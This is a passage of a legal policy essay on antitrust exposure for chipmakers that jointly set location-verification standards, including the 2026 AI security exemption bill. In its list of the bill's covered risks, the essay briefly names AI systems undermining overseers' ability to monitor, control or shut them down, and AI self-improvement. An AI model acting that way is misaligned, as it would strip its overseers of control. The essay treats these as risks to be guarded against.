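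The promise to ship only certified chips may help the start-up, because customers who do not want the feature have to buy from someone else. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the Supreme Court reasoned that companies cannot recover damages for a conspiracy that raises their competitors' prices, because they stand to gain from it. The start-up can claim the $60 million only because two of the makers also refused to install its chips. A buyer who had to pay more for a chip with an unwanted feature would have a better claim against the promise to ship. There could be many such buyers, and the Act would not stop them from recovering treble damages from the makers.

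### If a government requires the feature

A legal requirement would reduce the damages. Under *Allied Tube* and *Sessions Tank Liners*, the start-up probably could not recover for export sales that a Commerce Department rule prohibited. The makers would also not need a promise about exports, because none of them could lawfully win foreign customers by leaving the feature out.

This works only if the law itself excludes the start-up's chip. If Commerce accepted inspections instead of pings, as the Chip Security Act would allow, the start-up could still lawfully export its chip. The makers' stricter standard would then have caused the lost sales, and the whole loss might count as market harm. A flexible rule would be better for competition but would give the makers less protection.

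An informal request from officials would not make chipmakers immune from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because government employees had known about their scheme and tolerated it. Chipmakers that acted on an encouraging letter from the Commerce Department would be in a similar position.

The Council would probably keep its own protection after a government adopted its standard. Congress passed the 2004 Act partly because private standards were replacing government specifications.

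### Registering as a joint venture

The makers could protect themselves, and not just the Council, by registering as a joint venture. The law covers two or more companies that work together to develop engineering techniques, test prototypes or exchange research information, among other things. They do not need balanced membership or an appeals process, but they have to name all the parties in their notification and report any change in membership within 90 days. Each party can then be liable for only single damages for conduct that the notification covers.

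In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) considers whether AI model developers could use these provisions. He notes that the definition of a joint venture seems broad enough to include informal cooperation. But the provisions guarantee rule-of-reason treatment only to those "making or performing a contract" to carry out the venture. Chipmakers would therefore need a written agreement, preferably a more precise one than 3GPP's.

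The exclusions in section 4301(b) are much broader than those for standards bodies. They cover any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" the members' own production or distribution, with a few exceptions that would not help here. The promise to ship only certified chips would affect both production and distribution. Even a promise to build the feature into each member's next chip would apparently be excluded, because it requires members to produce something. Unlike the exclusion for sharing price information, those for production and distribution agreements have no exception for what the venture reasonably requires.

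It is also doubtful that the definition covers certification. It covers testing in connection with products the venture itself makes, but the Council would test chips made by individual companies. The makers could argue that certification counts as testing engineering techniques, which the definition also includes. That argument would be easier to defend for prototypes than for finished chips already on sale.

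The venture could make something itself, such as a security module that each member buys for its chips. This would give more protection to agreements about the module, but not to agreements about the rest of the chip. Under section 4306, the limit on damages applies to joint production only if the main facilities are in the United States. This could be a problem for the four makers, because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

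If a court accepted that the venture covered both the specification and certification, the four makers would owe $220 million instead of $300 million. Without the promise and the $60 million loss it caused, they would owe $40 million instead of $120 million. So registration could be valuable to companies that only design and test a common standard.

The rules for joint ventures and standards bodies may also conflict. If the Council became open and balanced enough to qualify as a standards body, section 4303(e) would preserve its members' full liability for the standards work. Read literally, that liability would remain even if the members had also registered as a joint venture, so a closed consortium could protect the four companies better than an open one. Congress probably did not intend that result.

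### Consortia that have registered

Companies in the chip industry have registered as joint ventures for decades. Silicon Integration Initiative, a consortium that works on chip design, first filed a notification in December 1988, according to a 2023 notice from the Department of Justice. The consortium keeps its membership open and reports changes to it. Its August 2025 filing reported that eight members had joined and seven had left, according to PolicyRisk's *Silicon Integration Initiative Updates Members, Maintains Legal Protections* (2025). The new members included UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and two companies from mainland China, according to a later Department of Justice notice. Sematech, a consortium that worked on chip manufacturing, also registered with the Department of Justice.

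Some groups that write standards register as joint ventures. One is the Open Group, which publishes technology standards and is the successor to the Open Software Foundation, which Addamax sued. A 2024 Department of Justice notice of changes in the Open Group's membership names AMD. PolicyRisk's *Open Group Welcomes Fresh Tech and Uni Members Worldwide* mentions a 2026 notice from another joint venture, the Blockchain Security Standards Council. By contrast, ASTM registers as a standards body, and its 2025 Department of Justice notice refers to a list of its activities, not to changes in its membership.

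A chipmakers' group would have plenty of precedent for filing a notice under the Act, and foreign members would not prevent it. But a notice does not show that a court would limit damages for a consortium's certification program. It is also unclear whether the groups behind existing attestation specifications, such as the Trusted Computing Group, have filed.

### Open procedures and security secrets

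A standard meant to stop smuggling has to work even if smugglers have read it. Much of it can still be public, because a well-designed location check depends on keeping the chip's private key secret. The Council could therefore publish the message format, the time limit and the method of signing.

Some test results are more sensitive. If a laboratory finds a way to extract the key from a particular chip, publishing the details would help anyone who owns that chip extract its key. But the findings in the U.S. Code call for "readily available access to essential information" about a standard. If the Council failed the start-up's chip because of an attack it refused to describe, the start-up could not fix the chip or appeal effectively.

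A reasonable compromise would be to publish how well a chip must resist attacks and let an independent laboratory keep the collection of attacks confidential. The laboratory could show each applicant only the attacks that worked on its own chip. A court might accept this as open enough, although the Act does not address the question.

Keeping out foreign experts can also weaken security. In comments to BIS, the export control office, one organization warned that large companies excluded from standards work might not share the security flaws they found. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a location standard, because engineers in China may be among the first to see how smugglers get around it, but it depends on those engineers wanting to report what they saw.

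### Chinese members and export controls

US export rules have already made standards work harder. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that generally need a license to receive US technology. *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, the 2024 rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised those rules, reports that US companies then stopped sharing technical information in international standards bodies where listed companies took part. It also reports that some standards bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings, and that one organization expected its lawyers to keep it out of some meetings unless BIS changed the rules.

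BIS acknowledged that its controls had introduced "an element of non-openness" that conflicted with Circular A-119. It concluded that losing US influence over standards was a far greater threat to national security than sharing some low-level technology.

Under the current rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Patents and standards-related activity*, companies can share technology without a license if they meet three conditions. They must release the technology for standards work. It must belong to a permitted category, such as items not on the control list, items controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or certain encryption technology. The standard must be public, or the participants must intend to publish it.

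The Council could probably discuss how a chip signs its location report, because that is mostly encryption technology. It probably could not share the internal design of an advanced AI chip, which Commerce controls for other reasons. Chinese engineers might therefore be able to join a meeting about message formats but not one about protecting a particular chip against tampering. If the Council kept the whole standard secret, it would not meet the publication condition.

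The export rule is broader than the 2004 Act in one respect. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”* explains that eligibility depends on the activity, not the type of organization, so a closed consortium can use the rule too. BIS also removed wording that had limited the rule to standards that are not mandatory, so a location standard could still benefit from the rule if Commerce later required it.

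Industry groups wanted BIS to go further. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), an alliance called TTRA argued that BIS had no clear legal basis for limiting public standards work to certain categories of technology. It saw little difference between sharing information in an open standards meeting and presenting it at a public conference, which the export rules already allow. The comparison is weaker for early drafts and test data, which participants may never publish.

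Other critics discuss RISC-V, an open standard for how software and a processor interact. Export Compliance Daily's *Don’t Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says* (2024) reports a warning from ITIF, a technology policy institute, that restricting US participation could leave American companies with a US-only version while the rest of the world used the open one. Companies would then have to design expensive chips for two standards. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* adds that RISC-V contains no sensitive intellectual property and that companies can help develop it without revealing any.

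These arguments apply fairly well to a common report format, since data centers around the world could use it, but less well to tamper resistance, where a better understanding of the design could help someone defeat it.

Export controls are also expanding beyond China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires licenses to send advanced chips and related technology to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain US-headquartered companies. Although it was not written for standards work, it could make it harder to include local engineers from the countries where officials worry about smuggling and where location checks would be most useful.

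Another rule would extend Entity List restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by listed ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones it until January 10, 2027. If it takes effect, the Council would have to check who owns its foreign members before giving them any technology outside the permitted categories.

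If the Council excluded every Chinese company, a court might find that it was not open. A rule that withheld only what export law prohibits it from providing would be easier to defend, because a standards body cannot be expected to break the law. Huawei may have little stake in a standard for US exports, but a foreign data center that lawfully buys the chips clearly has one, even if its owner is Chinese.

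### Amendments that would make the Act fit

The most obvious change would be to limit participants to single damages too. Engineers could then contribute without exposing their employers to treble damages, and a company like ESET, which voted against the standard it was sued over, would face less risk. But the change would also weaken deterrence. Suppose chipmakers gain $100 million by excluding competitors, the victims lose the same amount, and victims win one time in three. Treble damages would cost the chipmakers $100 million on average, canceling the gain. Single damages would cost them about $33 million, leaving them about $67 million ahead.

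Standards work leaves more of a public record than a secret cartel does, so victims may have a better chance of winning than this example assumes. Congress could also protect only participants that disclosed their interests, gave accurate evidence and followed the procedures. That would exclude James and Hardin, who hid their part in the *Hydrolevel* letter. It might not exclude Allied Tube, because the jury found that Allied had not broken the standards body's rules. To exclude companies like Allied, Congress would need to deny protection to those that manipulate a vote, even when the rules allow it.

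A narrower reform would make each participant pay only its own share. Suppose the four makers had the same relative market shares as Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon at the end of 2025, and a court divided single damages of $100 million in those proportions. The company in AMD's position would owe about $5 million, while today it could owe the full $300 million. The reform would remove much of the pressure on minor participants to settle. But market share is a poor measure of blame, since a small company might have organized the scheme. The start-up would also bear the loss if one defendant could not pay.

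Congress could protect participants only for writing the specification, and leave certification and any agreement about shipping under the ordinary antitrust rules. This would fit the difference in risk fairly well, because a published specification leaves buyers free to choose other chips. It would also be easier to pass than broad protection for some of the world's richest companies. But a specification can do harm by itself, as a 20 ms limit would if it had no technical purpose. This narrower protection also would not solve the problem of going first, since each maker could help write the specification and then leave the feature out.

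Another condition could be that no chipmaker may own the certification laboratory, choose its managers or decide appeals. This would address the conflict of interest in *Hydrolevel*, where the volunteer who answered the question had helped a competitor write it. It would also keep one chipmaker from running the servers that check another's chips.

Independent testing is harder to achieve in a market this small. A laboratory that gets nearly all its fees from four customers may hesitate to fail their chips, and few people outside those companies know the hardware well enough to test it. Government funding or a fee on every certified chip could make the laboratory less dependent on those customers. Congress would also have to widen the Act's definition to cover a separate testing laboratory.

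Congress could also update the reference to the 1998 circular and state that a standards body remains open if it withholds details of unrepaired security flaws or obeys export controls. This would remove an uncertainty for the Council. However, a dominant chipmaker could then label ordinary design information a security secret and keep it from competitors. An outside reviewer with access to the withheld material could check for this, but the review would add cost and delay.

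None of these changes would protect the promise to ship only certified chips. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests an amendment that would let AI developers agree to restrict output if the restriction is demonstrably linked to reducing a risk and goes through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". He has pauses in AI development in mind, but Congress could apply the same conditions to chips. The four makers might, for example, agree to ship only certified chips for two years while officials checked whether certification reduced smuggling.

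Such an exception would mean that no chipmaker had to add the feature before its competitors did, and buyers might be able to get chips without it again once the time limit expired. But it would also let competitors agree to stop selling a product, which antitrust law normally treats as one of the most harmful things they can do. Officials would have to monitor the agreement closely and could not make companies outside it comply. If Congress trusted officials to decide that every chip should have the feature, it could let them require it directly.

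## Other legal routes and the AI security bill of 2026

The 2004 Act limits what a standards body pays after it loses an antitrust suit. A bill now before Congress would go further for companies that work together on AI security. If they met its conditions, their conduct would not violate antitrust law. But the sponsors wrote the bill with AI models in mind, and a chipmakers' standard fits it only partly.

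Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (the 2026 bill) as S. 5105 on July 23, 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House version, H.R. 9914, the same day. The sponsors' main concern is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. According to a summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The sponsors argue that AI companies spot these attacks first but hesitate to plan a response with their competitors.

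### What the bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organization one of them controls, steals, copies, trains or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
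- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it, including auditors and government agencies, to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that makes one of these outcomes substantially more likely.
- Someone gains unauthorized access to AI, either creating a substantial risk of one of these outcomes or acting for one of the four countries.

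Companies could share information or assistance relating to any of these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI to reduce such a risk. Before starting the restriction, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the restriction's scope, but they would not need the department's approval. Sharing information would not require notice.

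The exemption would be an affirmative defense, so a company that relied on it in court would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The definition of "exclusive" allows an insubstantial part of the conduct to serve other purposes. A company that received information or assistance would also need reasonable internal controls on using them for other purposes. If AMD received location data from Nvidia for security reasons, for example, it would have to keep the data away from its sales staff.

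The provision on sharing does not permit price fixing, market allocation, monopolization, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. These exclusions do not apply to the provision on joint delays and limits, although the sponsors' summary presents them as a general rule. The omission may be deliberate, since an agreement to hold back a product resembles a boycott or a restriction of output. As a result, the provision does not expressly exclude companies that limit AI by jointly refusing to supply someone. They would still have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose, which a cartel using security as a pretext should be unable to do.

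The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the conduct if the companies failed to prove their defense. Even if they proved it, a court could stop the conduct if the Attorney General showed that it was reasonably likely to increase AI security risks overall. The risks might increase if several chipmakers adopted the same security module and it turned out to have a serious flaw.

### Could chipmakers use it?

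The bill protects any "non-Federal entity", a term from a 2015 cybersecurity law that includes private companies, nonprofits and state governments. Nvidia and AMD would qualify, as would the Council, the four makers' standards group in the earlier example. The bill also seems to cover some risks involving chips. It mentions covert AI development by hostile countries that tries to "evade detection or verification", and using smuggled chips is an obvious way to do that.

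If Nvidia suspected that a Malaysian company was buying chips for a Chinese lab, the bill would probably allow it to warn AMD. Nvidia could also show AMD how to protect a chip's private key, or supply a security module, because "assistance" includes hardware. But if both companies agreed not to sell to the Malaysian company, they would be organizing a boycott, which the sharing provision does not permit.

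The bill less clearly protects companies that agree on a standard. The sharing provision protects companies that "provide or exchange" something, while the provision on delays and limits also protects those that "enter into agreements". A court would probably treat the difference as intentional. On that reading, engineers from different companies could compare designs for a location check, but a decision to require one design in all the companies' chips might fall outside the exemption.

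Chipmakers could try to use the provision on limits instead. A promise to ship only chips that block very large training runs limits AI training, at least indirectly, while a promise to ship only chips that report their location mainly limits hardware sales. The bill's full title refers to "artificial intelligence frontier model risks", which supports a narrow reading of the provision, although the bill's definition of AI comes from a 2018 law that mentions systems developed in "physical hardware".

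Chipmakers have a better argument if their feature supports an agreement between AI developers. In another Lawfare article, Felstead discusses an essay in which Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The bill could protect such a pause. Usage attestation might help verify the pause, so a chipmaker that supplied the feature could claim to be assisting with the same risk. Under this argument, the bill would protect a feature for a particular group of developers more clearly than one that chipmakers put on every chip.

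The exclusive-purpose test may be the biggest obstacle. Nvidia could use location checks to enforce its terms of service, and all the chipmakers might hope the checks would persuade the US government to relax export controls. If such commercial aims were more than an insubstantial part of the project, the exemption would not apply. The 2004 Act has no similar test, and few industry standards would pass one.

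### What each law would cost its users

The 2004 Act asks a lot of a standards body's procedures and very little about its motives. The 2026 bill does the reverse.

| | 2004 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Qualifying standards bodies, but not competing participants | Any non-federal entity, including competitors |
| Required procedures | Openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus | Internal controls on shared information |
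| Protection | Rule of reason, and single damages after notification | No antitrust violation |
| Notice | Within 90 days of starting, with a published description | Before a joint delay or limit, and confidential |
| What a defendant must prove | Probably that it qualifies | Good faith and an exclusive security purpose |

In the Council example, the start-up lost $100 million and the four makers could owe $300 million. Under the bill, they would owe nothing if they proved the exemption and the full $300 million if they did not. If Congress instead guaranteed them single damages, they would owe $100 million. The exemption would therefore cost them less on average only if they had a better than two-in-three chance of proving it.

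Outsiders would lose more under the 2026 bill than under the 2004 Act. A start-up that sues a standards body covered by the 2004 Act can still recover its actual loss and ask a court to change the standard. If the bill's exemption applied, the start-up could do neither. It might not learn about the arrangement at all, because the bill exempts the notice from public records requests and lets the department use it only to decide whether to seek a court order. Some secrecy makes sense for a notice that describes an unrepaired security flaw, but it is harder to justify for the scope of an agreement that keeps products off the market.

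### The 2015 cybersecurity exemption

The bill follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets private companies share information about cyber threats, and help one another with them, without violating antitrust law. Schnabel and Crane recount in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that companies' lawyers had warned against exchanging this kind of information with competitors. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. The exemption's main benefit was certainty, and Schnabel and Crane concede that it may not have changed much about what was legal.

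Chipmakers can already use this law for some purposes. If one discovers a way to extract private keys from a widely used security processor, it can probably warn the others. The law does not cover agreements about which features every chip must have. It may not cover smuggling either, because buying a chip and moving it to another country is not necessarily an attack on a computer system.

The 2015 law also bars exchanges of customer lists and information about future competitive planning. The sponsors of the 2026 bill left both out of their list of prohibited exchanges. That could matter for chips, because location and usage records can reveal customers and competitive plans.

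The 2015 law is also temporary. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Congress renewed it in February 2026 only until the end of September, and Roll Call described a draft House bill that would extend it through fiscal year 2035. Short extensions are workable for companies that share a warning today, but an exemption that might expire in a few months is much less useful to chipmakers, which need years to design a feature and get it into most data centers.

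### The defense bill

Latta tried to add the AI exemption to the annual defense bill before he introduced it separately. His June 2026 proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate strategies for reducing AI risks, including by delay. The July bill is clearer because it protects the agreements themselves.

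Senators made a similar effort. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that they had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, but it apparently did not stay in the bill.

The separate bills have not moved far, and neither seems to have had a vote. AIP's bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), listed the introduction on July 23 as the Senate version's only action in its first week. wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) places that version with the Judiciary Committee. The House version started with nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to AIP.

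The defense bill was still pending in mid-November, when *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged Congress to pass it without harming the AI chip industry. As of early December, the antitrust exemption was still a proposal.

### The argument over exemptions

Schnabel and Crane give the fullest case for the bill. They cite testimony by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. He said that, because of antitrust concerns, members had talked cautiously about how to identify distillation but not about how to counter it. Developers could counter it by releasing a new model only to trusted partners at first. If several companies have comparable models, they would all have to do this for it to work, because a Chinese lab could copy any model it could reach. But a court might treat an agreement to do so as a restriction of output, which can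 be illegal per se.

Schnabel, Crane and Meserole are not neutral. Schnabel and Crane helped develop an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors through the Law Reform Institute, and Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit. Their legal point is still good, because under *Professional Engineers* a defendant who restricts competition for the sake of safety has little hope of winning.

Felstead also favors an exemption modeled on the 2015 law. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's publicly available models in 2025, and suggests that antitrust fears may have been the reason. That is possible, but the companies would also have had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor. ICLE, a research center that commented on the agencies' policy, argues that the main harm lies in joint projects that companies never start, and names semiconductors among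 the affected industries. Such harm is hard to measure, but AMD, Google and Nvidia worked together on the Caliptra security design without a new exemption, which is some evidence against it among chipmakers.

The dispute became more public in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for antitrust permission to let rivals coordinate to slow AI development. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October the Trump administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*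 (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

Ferguson's suspicion applies quite well to chips. Large makers could lobby for a location mandate, write a standard that suits their own products, and use an exemption to defeat a start-up's lawsuit. But the critics were mostly responding to requests for broad permission to slow AI development, and the 2026 bill is narrower. It would protect a slowdown only if the companies gave notice and proved that security was their exclusive purpose.

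In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about agreements between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobbying group, quotes seven answers without naming the experts. One thought a standards body might be able to address safety concerns under existing law. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that AI developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public. A third warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Only one was clearly open to an exemption, and that expert would also have accepted guidance.

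### Routes under existing law

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. The table compares several options for a chip standard, none of which would protect chipmakers from competition law outside the United States.

| Route | Could it stop a private damages suit? | Main weakness for a chip standard |
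|---|---|---|
| 2026 bill | Yes, if the makers prove an exclusive security purpose | The sponsors wrote it for AI models |
| 2015 exemption | Yes, for sharing about cyber threats | It does not cover agreements on product features |
| Business review letter | No | It covers only the facts that the applicants describe |
| Collaboration guidelines | No | The agencies can withdraw them |
| State authorization | Yes, if the state actively supervises | Makers sell chips worldwide |
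| Federal mandate | Yes, for losses that the law itself causes | Officials have to choose what to require |

Chipmakers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, as the phone operators' association GSMA did. Schnabel and Crane object that such letters often take months, which is too slow when companies discover an urgent risk. They also object that joint venture notifications require a formal contract, which researchers who need to act quickly may not have time to arrange. Both objections are weaker for chips, since writing a standard takes much longer than getting a letter, and its authors can easily sign a contract first. Felstead suggests that the department could invite requests so that companies see less risk in coming forward.

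A letter could be particularly useful for a promise to ship only certified chips. The department could decide for national security reasons not to challenge the promise, even if a court would not accept those reasons as a defense, but the start-up could still sue.

General guidelines would reach more companies. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on collaborations among competitors. These included a "safety zone" for most collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of exemptions does not mean he opposes guidance.

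On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into possible replacements. American Action Forum, a policy institute, wrote that the withdrawal had left companies uncertain, especially those without antitrust expertise. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) welcomed the inquiry, and the Mercatus Center argued in a comment that collaboration on AI can promote competition. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, sounded more cautious in April, when he said he wanted the United States to be a "giant" in AI but did not want companies to break the law on information sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). The agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security when Schnabel and Crane wrote their article after the July bill.

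Restoring the old guidelines would do little for the largest chipmakers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together shipped about 97% of the computing power in Voronoi's comparison, far above their 20% limit. New guidelines would help these companies more if they covered specific conduct, such as agreeing on a report format or sharing only whether a chip has passed its location check. They still would not bind courts or private plaintiffs, because guidelines only describe how the agencies expect to enforce the law.

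### Authorization by a state

A state could give companies stronger protection than the agencies can. *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that state governments can let AI companies coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. The argument relies on state-action immunity, which began with *Parker v. Brown*.

The state would have to do more than give its approval. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court set two conditions for private companies. The state must clearly express a policy of replacing competition, and it must actively supervise what the companies do. California failed the second because it never reviewed the producer-set wine prices it enforced. In *North Carolina Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court added that supervisors must review the substance of a decision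 and have the power to veto or change it.

A state that authorized a chip standard would therefore need officials who could judge, for example, whether a 20 ms time limit had a sound technical basis. Its authority would also be limited geographically. California could supervise an agreement about chips that companies sell there, but it probably could not authorize chipmakers to withhold chips from buyers in Texas or Malaysia. This makes the state route more suitable for agreements between AI developers on safety tests in one state than for agreements on a chip feature meant to stop smuggling abroad.

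### A direct mandate

A federal mandate, such as a location rule under the Chip Security Act, would replace the chipmakers' private agreement and make the government responsible for deciding that security is worth the loss of choice.

Under a mandate, large companies could still shape the rules to suit themselves. Commerce would depend heavily on chipmakers for technical advice, and petitioning immunity would generally cover that advice. A start-up harmed by the resulting rule would have to persuade Commerce to change it or challenge it in court.

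Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the usual requirements for public comment and from ordinary judicial review. If the same exemption applied to a location rule, a start-up excluded by the government could have fewer ways to challenge its exclusion than one excluded by a private standard.
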